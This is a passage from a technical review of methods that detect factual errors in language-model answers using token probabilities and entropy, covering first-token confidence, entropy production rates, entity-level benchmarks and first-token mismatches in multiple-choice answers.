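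Scores computed after the model answers fall in a similar range. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA for the log-probability of Gemma 3 27B's finished answer. On trivia, a simple question-only probe does not consistently beat untrained scores at this level. However, the probe does not depend on the answer's wording, so it could still work when the first token is "The".

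## The view that one position is too little to read

A long response can contain dozens of facts, and its first token is usually not part of any of them. Some researchers think reading one position is not enough, because the useful signal appears at the start of an error, which may be hundreds of tokens into the response. Some try to find where the error begins, while others summarise the entropy of every token.

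### Entropy where an error begins

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured how entropy changes within an error. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with each hallucinated span marked. The tasks are question answering, summarisation and turning structured data into prose. A hallucination here is text that conflicts with the source material or adds unsupported information, so this is not closed-book question answering.

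Snel and Oh recomputed the logits for responses by Mistral-7B and three Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each model's responses contained 1,395 to 1,953 hallucinated spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens. They grouped the hallucinated tokens by position in the span and used AUROC to measure how well entropy separated each group from all the accurate tokens.

The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a span in all four models, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. The contrast was clearer with entropy than with perplexity, the probability of the chosen token or any of several statistics of the raw logits. A likely reason for the contrast is that the first wrong token largely determines the rest of the phrase, as it does in short answers.

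"First" here refers to the first token of a hallucinated span, not of the response. Responses with any hallucination had about two hallucinated spans on average, so a single score from the start of the response could not locate them all. The AUROC for the first hallucinated token also varied widely around its average within individual responses.

Snel and Oh compared hallucinated spans with the opening tokens of accurate text to check that the pattern was specific to errors. They left out the first token of each response because its logits differ from those of later tokens whether or not it is hallucinated. This difference is a problem when comparing the first token with others in the same response, but it matters less for phi_first, which is compared at the same position across questions, because it affects right and wrong answers alike.

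However, the comparison has a weakness, because the start of an accurate response differs from the start of an accurate name or date. Many accurate tokens are function words or the ends of words, which are easy to predict. Part of the 0.8 may therefore arise because errors tend to begin at content words. A stricter test would compare the first tokens of wrong names with the first tokens of right ones.

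*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a similar rise in average entropy across 1,136 hallucinated spans, from 1.18 just before the span to 1.66 at its first token. It also reports that an entropy difference of 0.295 in comparisons across models shrank to 0.090 when both texts came from the same model. Some of the apparent error signal therefore comes from differences in writing style.

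### Where entropy would rise in a biography

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", where the date is right but the birthplace is wrong. The table uses invented probabilities to show how entropy might change if the model had learned the date but not the town. It treats each word as one token and ignores punctuation.

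| Token | What the model has to choose | Assumed probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | A pronoun or the man's name | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 |
| was; born | Almost nothing | 0.98, 0.02 each | 0.10 each |
| on | "on" or "in" | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.61 |
| March; 9; 1941 | A date it knows | 0.95, 0.05 each | 0.20 each |
| in | Whether to add a place | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Ramos | A town it does not know | 0.1 for each of ten towns | 2.30 |
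| Mejia | The rest of the name | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.10 |

If the model predicted the town as reliably as the date, the entropy at that word would be 0.20 instead of 2.30. The entropy at "He" would be 0.33 either way, so one could not detect the error from it. Without the error, the average entropy over the sentence would fall from 0.48 to 0.27, and the maximum from 2.30 to 0.67.

The average becomes less useful as the text gets longer. In a biography of 100 tokens, the same error would raise the average by only 0.02. The maximum would still be at least 2.30, but a longer text has more places where a harmless choice of wording could produce a value that high.

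Some errors have more than one entropy peak. In an invented date, the month, the day and the year are separate guesses, so entropy could rise three times within one hallucinated span. The AUROCs just above 0.5 for later tokens are averages over spans with one peak and spans with several.

### The entropy production rate

Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, average entropy over the whole answer, using only the K most probable tokens at each position. If p(k, j) is the probability of the k-th most likely token at position j, and the answer has n tokens, the entropy production rate is

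EPR = (1/n) Σ H(j), where H(j) = −Σ p(k, j) log₂ p(k, j)

The base-2 logarithm gives bits instead of nats. The biography sentence would have an EPR of 0.69 bits with the error and 0.39 bits without it. Computing EPR requires no training.

A second version, WEPR, learns how much weight to give each rank. It splits the entropy at a position into one contribution per rank, s(k, j) = −p(k, j) log₂ p(k, j), and computes

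WEPR = β(0) + (1/n) Σⱼ Σₖ β(k) s(k, j) + Σₖ γ(k) maxⱼ s(k, j)

The middle term is a weighted average over positions. The last term takes each rank's largest contribution anywhere in the answer, so one uncertain position can count even if the model was confident everywhere else. With K = 15, logistic regression has 31 weights to fit, and Moslonka and colleagues consider hundreds to thousands of marked answers a realistic amount of training data.

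Moslonka and colleagues tested Mistral-Small-24B, Falcon-3-10B, Phi-4 and Ministral-8B, sampling answers at temperature 1. Gemma-3-12B graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades in 95.7% of 1,333 cases. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models. HalluDetect is an earlier classifier that also uses token probabilities from one answer. Both it and WEPR were trained only on TriviaQA. SelfCheckGPT compared ten samples.

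| Test | SelfCheckGPT | EPR | HalluDetect | WEPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.754 | 0.774 | 0.819 | 0.843 |
| WebQuestions | 0.641 | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.693 |
| Financial report, missing pages | 0.694 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.869 |

Learning the weights added 0.07 to the AUROC on TriviaQA and 0.04 on WebQuestions, where the questions were unfamiliar. For the financial test, the researchers wrote 50 questions about one company's annual report, generated answers with and without the relevant pages, and measured how well the score detected which answers lacked them. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 0.07 either way. A model without the right page may also be uncertain without inventing anything.

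Moslonka and colleagues did not compare either score with the entropy of the first token alone. *On the Tip of the Tongue* found that averaging over all the answer's tokens barely improved on using the first for Llama-3.1-8B, so WEPR's gain may come largely from the learned weights rather than from the extra positions. Fitting the same weights to the first content token alone would show whether it does. Moslonka and colleagues also observed that false alarms caused by wording were more common at the beginning of a response.

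The same weights can score each token as the model writes it. Annotators judged these token scores acceptable in 78% of 334 examples. The paper describes the whole-answer score as confidence that the answer is right, but the token score as a risk of hallucination, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.

### The distribution of token entropies

Villani and colleagues argue that an average discards too much and that the whole distribution of token entropies differs between right and wrong answers. Their Calibrated Entropy Score starts from a set of reference answers. For any entropy z, F(z) is the share of tokens in those answers with an entropy of z or less. The score for a new answer combines its mean and maximum entropy:

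CES = √( F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy) )

If 70% of reference tokens had an entropy of at most 0.48 nats and 98% had at most 2.30, the biography sentence would score √(0.70 × 0.98), or 0.83. If 60% had at most 0.27 nats and 80% had at most 0.67, the version with a known birthplace would score 0.69. Higher scores indicate a likely hallucination.

They tested ten models, including four from OpenAI, on eight question sets. These covered trivia, biomedicine, reading comprehension and arithmetic, with 500 greedy answers for each combination. The median AUROCs over the 80 combinations were:

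| Score | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Calibrated Entropy Score | 0.653 |
| Mean entropy | 0.652 |
| Perplexity | 0.652 |
| Number of tokens | 0.562 |

The gain over the plain mean is statistically significant across the 80 combinations, but too small to matter in practice. Villani and colleagues also tried 44 variants built from the mean, median, maximum and quartiles. None of the scores they describe uses the first token alone.

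Their evidence that the distributions differ in shape is also weaker than it looks. Entropies in right and wrong answers differed significantly in 72 of the 80 combinations, and in all 80 after the researchers subtracted each group's mean. But many tokens in both groups probably have almost no entropy. Subtracting a different mean from each group moves these near-zero values apart, which by itself creates a difference that the test can detect.

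The reference answers need hardly any labels. Replacing half the reference tokens with tokens from wrong answers changed the median AUROC by only 0.0002. This makes sense because F always increases with entropy. F can change how the mean and the maximum combine, but it cannot change which of two answers ranks higher on either one alone.

Villani and colleagues prove that the score's errors become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. For an answer of m tokens and a vocabulary of d, the chance of a false alarm is at most

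exp( −2m(μ − μ₀)² / (log d)² )

where μ₀ is the average entropy in right answers and μ is the level at which the test raises an alarm. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a margin of half a nat, guaranteeing a false-alarm rate below 5% would take about 800 tokens. Errors fell faster than this in simulations, but the answers in the question sets typically had only 4 to 15 tokens. At about ten tokens, Villani and colleagues put the error rates at roughly 30 to 40%.

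The proof also assumes that the token entropies in a wrong answer are independent draws from one distribution, and those in a right answer from another. Snel and Oh's results suggest that this assumption fails for long text. If only the first token of each error stands out, a response with one error in 500 tokens would have almost the same distribution of token entropies as a response with none, and longer responses would not be easier to tell apart.

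### False alarms in long text

Yeh and colleagues built a dataset called HalluEntity to test whether token probabilities can locate errors in long text. It contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and divided into 18,785 "entities", which include ordinary words as well as names and dates. GPT-4o labelled the entities using an existing list of true and false statements about each person, and the researchers checked the labels. About 15% of the entities are hallucinated.

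The researchers ran the biographies through 17 open models and averaged each score over an entity's tokens. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. Precision is the share of flagged entities that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong entities that the score flags, both at the threshold that best balances them.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
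| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Out of 1,000 entities, 150 would be wrong. Entropy would flag 129 of them, along with about 630 correct ones. Claim-Conditioned Probability, which groups alternative tokens by meaning, did best with a threshold that flags everything. Using a larger model improved most scores by less than 0.01.

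In *HalluEntity* (2025), the published version of the study, Yeh and colleagues explain one source of false alarms. When a biography lists three real films that an actress appeared in, the titles could come in any order. Several tokens are therefore plausible at the start of the list, and entropy is high even though every continuation would be true. Alternative names cause the same problem in short answers, but it is less likely when a question has one right answer.

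Errors and uncertainty also tended to occur in different parts of a sentence. The model hallucinated 9% of the first six words and 36% of the last six, but scores based on token probability gave more false alarms at the start and missed more errors towards the end.

The two best scores, SAR and Focus, also use context. SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the sentence. Focus counts only names, numbers and other keywords, and raises a token's score if the model attends to earlier uncertain tokens. It could flag a wrong football club at the end of a sentence because an earlier phrase was uncertain. In *Enoki* (2026), a direct prompt to GPT-5.2 had an AUROC of 0.776 on HalluEntity, about the same as Focus, and the paper's own best method had 0.797.

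HalluEntity probably understates how well entropy works. The probabilities come from models that did not write the text, so they measure how well Llama predicts ChatGPT's words rather than ChatGPT's own uncertainty. Averaging over an entity's tokens also dilutes any peak at the first token.

### Why short answers are a different task

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They used each model's own probabilities and scored each entity by its highest-scoring token. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, labelled names, dates and citations in long responses as supported or not, and a human annotator agreed with its labels on 84% of a sample of 50. The table gives AUROCs for entropy and for a linear probe on the activations at each token.

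| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, entropy | Llama-3.1-8B, probe | Llama-3.3-70B, entropy | Llama-3.3-70B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| LongFact, long factual responses | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| HealthBench, long medical responses | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

Entropy was much better at detecting errors in short answers than in long responses, even though Obeso and colleagues always measured it at the entity. Finding the right position is therefore only part of the difficulty. A version of semantic entropy adapted to long text did no better, with an AUROC on LongFact of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.71 for the larger.

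Probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. When probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones, the loss was less than 0.05.

These results limit the claim for first-token confidence but do not contradict it. If a user asks only where the man in the biography was born, and the model replies "Ramos Mejia", the first content token of the response is also the first token of the error. Its entropy would be 2.30 nats if the model were guessing and 0.20 if it had learned the birthplace. Gabriel and Wang measure phi_first at the same kind of position where Snel and Oh found the signal, and the weak signal at later tokens fits the finding that those tokens add little in short answers. HaluProbe's result for the first token was near chance, but its combination of all tokens did no better, so it does not support reading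 more positions either.

The two views therefore describe different tasks. In a one-fact answer, any error would start where the response starts. In a biography, a system would need a separate reading at the start of every name, date and number, and some way to tell uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about order or wording.

### Access to token probabilities

These methods need different kinds of access to the model:

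| Method | What it needs from the model | Marked examples |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | Top probabilities at one position | None |
| EPR | Top probabilities at every position | None |
| WEPR | Top probabilities at every position | Hundreds or thousands of answers |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | Top probabilities at every position | Optional |
| Focus | All probabilities, and attention weights | None |
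| Obeso and colleagues' probe | Activations at every position | Thousands of long responses |

Focus and the probe require a model whose internals the user can inspect. The other methods can work through a commercial interface if it returns token probabilities, although Villani and colleagues note that some providers return none. Providers can also change limits such as OpenAI's 20 tokens per position, so a system that relies on them may stop working when a new model replaces the old one.

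According to Moslonka and colleagues, OpenAI's API and vLLM, a common program for running open models, typically return probabilities computed from the raw logits. A user who lowers the sampling temperature therefore still gets the original distribution.

The entropy lost by cutting the list off at K tokens has an upper limit. If the missing tokens have a total probability of Q and the model could choose among N tokens in all, the loss in nats is at most

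Q × log( (N − K) / Q )

which is the case where the missing tokens are all equally likely. For a confident prediction, the loss is negligible. In 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral-Small-24B, the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001.

When a prediction is uncertain, leaving out the less likely tokens can cause a large error in the entropy. Suppose 20 tokens have a probability of 4% each and another 200 have 0.1% each. The true entropy is 3.96 nats, but the top 20 tokens contribute only 2.58. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, as phi_first does with its top 100, gives 3.00, the maximum for 20 tokens. A distribution with only those 20 tokens, all equally likely, would also give 3.00, so the two would look equally uncertain.

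Even so, truncation rarely makes a doubtful answer look certain. For Falcon-3-10B on TriviaQA, WEPR's AUROC stopped improving at about eight to ten candidate tokens per position. But that result is for whole answers, and a method that uses only the first content token may need more candidates, because entropy tends to be highest there.

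## Which token is read, and whether it stands for the answer

First-token confidence relies on the response starting with the answer, but models often start with something else, such as a line break, an article, a polite phrase or a refusal. Researchers disagree about how much the distribution at that position still reveals about the answer.

### A line break before the answer

Snyder and colleagues report that 96% of responses in their experiments began with a line break. For the two Falcon models on birthplaces, they give 82%, with the other 18% beginning with the word "where". Everywhere else, they give 99.5%, with the rest beginning with a punctuation mark. These figures average to about 98%, which doesn't quite match the reported 96%. The classifiers trained on softmax probabilities and activations still beat guessing, with average AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.77.

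Almost every response opened with the same token, a line break, so the classifiers can't have worked by learning which opening tokens go with wrong answers. Snyder and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, the activations and probabilities behind the line break are vectors of thousands of numbers, which can hold far more information than the character itself. Second, the model has already processed the whole question by this point, and everything that follows depends on its own computation, so signs of a coming error could already be present.

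Both explanations show that the information could be there, but they don't show that the model has already retrieved the answer. The model runs through all its layers again after the line break, so it might not retrieve the answer until then. The classifiers might also be detecting difficult types of question.

The probabilities could contain a signal that entropy mostly misses, as this invented example shows. Suppose the question asks for a city, and the model is almost certain to begin with a line break. The last column assumes that the other tokens keep their relative probabilities after the line break.

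| Case | Line break | Other tokens | Entropy before the line break (nats) | Entropy after it (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the city | 0.97 | "Paris" 0.03 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Guesses | 0.97 | 30 cities, 0.001 each | 0.24 | 3.40 |
| Knows the city, less certain of the layout | 0.90 | "Paris" 0.10 | 0.33 | 0 |

The guess has 3.40 nats more entropy than the known answer when entropy is measured after the line break. The first two rows differ by only 0.10 nats before it, so a slightly less predictable layout is enough to give a known answer higher entropy than a guess. A classifier that receives every token's probability could still learn to ignore the line break.

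*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where very unlikely tokens carried a strong signal about correctness. The software package lm-polygraph computes P(True) by showing a model its proposed answer with the labels "(A) True" and "(B) False", then reads the probability of the word "True", although the model is usually about to write "(A" or "(B". On 500 TriviaQA questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million for three Qwen3 models. The score's average AUROC was 0.473, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the probability of "True" by the total for the two words raised the average to 0.860.

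A similar fix might work for line breaks. A program could remove formatting tokens from the distribution, rescale the remaining probabilities and compute the entropy without generating anything. In the invented example, this would give the values in the last column. The fix would fail if the model doesn't retrieve the answer until after the line break.

### Does position explain the weak entropy results?

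Snyder and colleagues found only small and inconsistent differences in entropy between right and wrong answers, while Gabriel and Wang report an average AUROC of 0.82 for phi_first. The line breaks could explain much of this gap, but this remains a hypothesis because neither study reports entropy at both positions in the same responses. The studies also used different models, prompts and marking methods.

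If position is the explanation, the prompt probably matters more than the rule for skipping tokens. Gabriel and Wang ask their models to use as few words as possible, so the answers may usually have come first, with no earlier tokens to skip. *On the Tip of the Tongue* used worked examples that led the model to start with the answer, and had no skipping rule. On TriviaQA, its AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were within about 0.03 of those for phi_first.

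Yeom and colleagues provide some evidence that an opening line break weakens the first-token signal. They gave the same short-answer prompt to base models, which have only learned to continue text, and to versions trained to follow instructions. The Qwen3.5 base models tended to begin with a line break, while the instruction-tuned versions tended to begin with the answer or "The".

| Qwen3.5 size | Probability of the line break, base model | AUROC of token probability, base model | AUROC of token probability, instruction-tuned | AUROC of the right answer's probability, base model |
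|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 24–84% | 0.524 | 0.759 | 0.902 |
| 2B | 93–98% | 0.307 | 0.744 | 0.881 |
| 4B | 96–99% | 0.296 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| 9B | 45–66% | 0.318 | 0.806 | 0.795 |

The AUROCs near 0.3 mean that wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones. This is probably because responses that began with a high-probability line break were almost always marked wrong, while the few right responses began directly with the answer, at a lower probability.

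The last column uses the total probability, at the first position, of all tokens that could begin an accepted answer. It can't serve as a predictor, because computing it requires knowing the right answer. But it shows that the base models' distributions contained information about the answer even when a line break was the most likely token.

Llama base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.755 to 0.812, no worse than their instruction-tuned versions. They also got nearly as many questions right as those versions, so they probably began with the answer more often than the Qwen base models did. However, base and instruction-tuned models differ in more than their opening tokens, and the Qwen base models each gave only about 30 to 90 right answers out of 3,000.

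Position does not seem to be the whole explanation, because Snyder and colleagues found equally small entropy differences at later tokens, where the answers should have been. However, they compared responses at fixed steps, and responses don't always reach the answer at the same step. One of Falcon-40B's responses, for example, simply repeated the question.

Yeom and colleagues avoided this problem by locating the answer by hand in 500 full-sentence responses from Qwen3.5-9B. Entropy peaked at the answer in both right and wrong responses, but the two groups overlapped so much that the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.055). The probability of the emitted token had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62 at and around the answer. When the same model gave short answers, the first token's log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.812.

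On this evidence, finding the start of the answer is not enough to restore the signal when the model answers in a full sentence. However, the experiment is small and the paper's figures are inconsistent. In wrong responses, the right answer's average probability at this point is 0.77 according to the main text but near zero according to the appendix.

Another experiment in *Scoring the Wrong Question* comes closest to testing position alone. It gave each model a multiple-choice question and a short note about the passage the question was based on. The model had to forecast how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, choosing 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. The quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, so the Qwen3 models were about to write a letter instead of a forecast.

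The researchers computed a forecast from the five numbers' probabilities at that position and tested how well it predicted whether the same model, given only the note, answered correctly. The average AUROC was 0.493. It rose to 0.615 when they started the response with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number would come next. Starting it with just "Number:" worked equally well. Unlike P(True), the forecast without this added text was at chance even though it had been rescaled to the permitted options from the start. Reading the wrong position can therefore hide a signal completely, but this result concerns forecasts, not the entropy of an answer.

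In longer text, the choice of tokens may matter less. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) kept reasoning models' responses fixed and changed only which tokens counted towards the average certainty. Later pieces of a word had higher certainty than the first piece, as expected if the first piece largely determines the rest. Yet dropping the later pieces improved how well average certainty ranked right responses above wrong ones in only six to eight of 15 settings, depending on the measure of certainty.

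### One answer with several openings

Even without a line break, the first token may not correspond to a single answer. A model that always answers Paris might begin with "Paris", "The" or "It", while a model whose answers are split among several people named Adam might always begin with "Adam". The table compares first-token entropy with the entropy over answers, which ignores wording.

| Possible responses and their probabilities | First-token entropy (nats) | phi_first | Entropy over answers (nats) |
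|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.5, "The capital is Paris" 0.3, "It is Paris" 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 0 |
| "Paris" 0.5, "Lyon" 0.3, "Marseille" 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| "Adam Smith" 0.5, "Adam Levine" 0.3, "Adam Lambert" 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The first two models would get the same confidence score, though one is certain and the other is not. The third would get a perfect score while being as uncertain as the second. The relationship is exact:

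H(first token) = H(answer) + H(text | answer) − H(rest of text | first token)

The second term on the right is the average uncertainty about wording once the answer is fixed. The last term is the average uncertainty that remains after the first token. The formula follows from splitting the entropy of the whole response in two ways, either by answer and then wording or by first token and then the rest. First-token entropy therefore equals the entropy over answers only when the two extra terms cancel. The simplest such case is when each answer has one wording and its own first token.

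A prompt that asks for a very short answer makes the wording term smaller. Gabriel and Wang's skipping rule doesn't reduce this term, because it keeps "The" and "It". With these openings, different answers can also share a first token, as "It is Paris" and "It is Lyon" do.

Grouping tokens by the answer they begin would remove the effect of wording at the first token. Yeom and colleagues tried this on errors where the right answer had at least 20% of the probability, but the model began with a token that fitted none of the right answer's accepted forms. Picking the most likely group instead of the most likely token corrected about 6 to 7% of these errors in the two largest base models, but about 2% in their instruction-tuned versions. In large chat models, splitting probability among wordings of the same answer therefore seldom causes these errors. It could still lower the confidence of right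 answers, which this experiment did not measure.

When a model reasons or explains before answering, its first token can be almost unrelated to whether the answer is right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995, and that forcing the model to start with much less likely tokens made little difference to its accuracy. *On the Tip of the Tongue* found, however, that the first token affects accuracy in short factual answers.

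### Different answers with the same opening

Yeom and colleagues tested whether entropy at the second token could help identify wrong answers whose first token matches an accepted form of the right answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this entropy averaged 1.32 when the second token departed from every accepted form, as in "Adam Lambert" for Adam Smith, and 0.26 when the second token still matched. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the averages were 0.59 and 0.10. Measuring entropy at the second token could therefore catch some of these errors, though the difference was smaller in the larger model.

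Most of the errors, 64% for the smaller model and 83% for the larger, belonged to the group whose second token still matched. The paper's example is "George Washington Carver", a wrong answer where the right one is "George Washington". But under the paper's marking rule, a response is right if it contains an accepted answer, so this one would normally be marked right. Many of the real cases may instead be right answers marked wrong, as suggested earlier.

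Wrong answers that diverge from the correct answer at the second token make up only about 9% of errors for the 8-billion-parameter model and 6% for the larger one, close to the 7% in *On the Tip of the Tongue*.

Formatting can also give different answers the same first token. *Scoring the Wrong Question* tested a 1-to-5 rating prompt. Adding a space before each number raised the options' total first-token probability from about 0.00001 to 0.994 for Qwen3-4B. But the space became the first token of all five options, so every text got the same first-token score.

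### Multiple choice, where a letter is the whole answer

Multiple-choice questions should avoid both problems, because each answer is a single letter with no alternative wording. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models in this format, with two versions of the prompt and 599,396 prompts in total. To find the letter in each response, they first looked for a letter followed by a full stop, which avoids mistaking the article "A" for an answer.

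For the ten most accurate models, the maximum softmax probability ranked right answers above wrong ones significantly better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, question set and prompt. For the other four models, it did so in only 20 of 40.

The type of question also mattered. The average AUROC was 0.58 on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and 0.67 to 0.72 on the other four sets. WinoGrande was not unusually hard, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how well the probabilities predict errors.

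Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain. A right answer earned one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer lost c points. If the chance of being right is p, answering pays on average when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If the softmax probabilities were calibrated, the threshold would be one half for c = 1 and two thirds for c = 2. They were not, so the researchers chose each model's threshold using 20 marked questions. Twenty questions worked almost as well as half of all the questions, but ten gave much worse results. The scores below are points per 100 questions.

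| Model | c = 1, always answers | c = 1, may abstain | c = 2, always answers | c = 2, may abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | −41.9 | −1.1 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7 | 17.0 | −29.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 23.5 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 | 38.8 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

Abstaining helped most when errors were heavily penalized. A model that never answers scores zero, which makes the largest gains less impressive. With c = 2, five of the 14 models still scored below zero when they could abstain, so their users would have been better off with no answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo is better evidence that the signal is useful, because its net benefit rose from almost zero to 27 points.

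Yeom and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.974 to 0.999 for instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, but their score is the probability of the correct option. Computing this score requires the answer key, so these AUROCs are not comparable with those for the maximum softmax probability.

### When the most likely first letter is not the written answer

Many benchmarks skip the written response and take the option letter with the highest probability at the first token as the model's answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often this letter differs from the option chosen in the written response. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, and used trained classifiers to identify the choice in the text. The table gives results for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, when the prompt asked for only a single letter.

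| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For Llama 2 7B, the two methods disagree on more than half the questions, but their accuracies differ by only six points, so comparing accuracy alone would hide most of the mismatch. For predicting errors, the disagreement on individual questions matters more than the accuracy gap, because the confidence score may belong to an option the model didn't choose.

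Some mismatches come from refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" section, though the first-token method would still have produced a letter and a confidence score for each. On 414 opinion-survey questions, its refusal rate reached 51.4% and its mismatch rate 66.2%. A considerable share of mismatches remained even without refusals.

The prompt also changed the results. Telling the model to start with a single letter reduced mismatches on the survey questions for five of the six models, compared with a looser instruction. But a formatting example ending in "Answer: C" led Llama 2 70B to favour C as the first token about 85% of the time, against 32% with the single-letter instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the choices.

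*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways that reading the answer from the first token can fail. The model may begin with something other than a letter, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a letter that isn't its answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". The second failure is harder to detect because the first token is a valid option. The paper proposes writing the opening of the response for the model, so that the next token should be the chosen letter.

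A follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that Gemma 7B's first-token answer differed from its written answer 56.8% of the time. Its accuracy on MMLU was 50.8% by its written answers but only 30.2% by its first tokens. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", and the Llama 2 models always began with a space, so the researchers also took the letter probabilities at the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2. This made the chosen letters slightly more stable when the question changed in irrelevant ways, but still less stable than the written answers.

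They measured stability by repeating questions with typos, swapped words or reordered options, and computing the entropy of the resulting answers. This entropy describes how much the answers vary between runs, not the next-token distribution. With reordered options, the entropy was 1.04 bits for Llama 2 7B's first-token choices and 0.68 bits for its written answers. For Mistral 7B, which had a mismatch of only 10.2%, both values were 0.52 bits. First-token choices are thus about as stable as written ones when the model starts with its answer.

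Plaut and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using the letter in the written response. They failed to find an answer in only 0.3% of responses. But some models' probabilities were still of little use, with an average AUROC of only 0.57 for Llama 2 7B and 0.64 for Mistral 7B.

### From the chosen option to its letter

A letter's probability also depends on how the model connects the letter to an option. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt studied this in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), testing Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on easy science questions and a task that only requires copying a colour from the prompt. They trained probes to identify the winning option from the activations at several positions between the last option and the answer.

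A probe could already detect the winning option at the line break after the last option, in the network's middle layers. To find out whether the probe was detecting the option's content or its letter, the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, so the second option might now be labeled D. At the line break, the probe still identified the second option but not its new letter. Just before the answer, in the late layers, it identified the new letter but not the option.

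The researchers also replaced the part of the activations that the probe used with values from a different version of the prompt. Replacing it at the line break after the options had almost no effect on the output, but replacing it at the opening bracket just before the letter had a strong effect. They conclude that the models first choose an option by its content and then bind it to a letter shortly before writing the letter.

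A wrong letter can therefore come from choosing the wrong option or from attaching the wrong letter to the right one. The maximum softmax probability reflects uncertainty at both stages and cannot separate the two sources. Wong and colleagues used small models and did not test whether the earlier signal predicts errors. It is therefore unknown whether a probe at the end of the options would predict errors better than the maximum softmax probability does.

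### Does the mismatch persist in newer models?

The mismatch rates from 2024 come from models that are now old, and none of the later studies repeats the count on the strongest current ones. *Scoring the Wrong Question* reports a smaller check on three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, with reasoning mode off where they had one. Each model answered 240 ordinary multiple-choice questions with a clear instruction, and the most probable option letter matched the written answer every time the researchers could extract one.

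The problem returned when the prompt quoted a question that had its own instruction to choose a letter. In the forecasting experiment, scoring required a number, but 95 to 98% of the Qwen3 models' most likely first tokens were answer letters. Across nine models from several families, including one with 32 billion parameters, the permitted numbers had a median total probability below one half. Deleting the instruction to choose a letter removed the problem for the three smaller Qwen3 models.

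The researchers recommend adding up the probabilities of the permitted options' first tokens before using any score based on them. This requires no marked answers, and a low total shows that the model is about to write something other than a permitted option. A high total doesn't guarantee that the first token stands for the answer, as the rating example with the shared space shows. They therefore also recommend checking that the options start with different tokens and reading what the model writes.

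## Confident errors, and when low entropy should mean a right answer

Even if the first token represents the answer, its entropy measures only how undecided the model is. A model that had thoroughly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital would give that wrong answer with near-zero entropy, so any link between low entropy and correctness must come from training.

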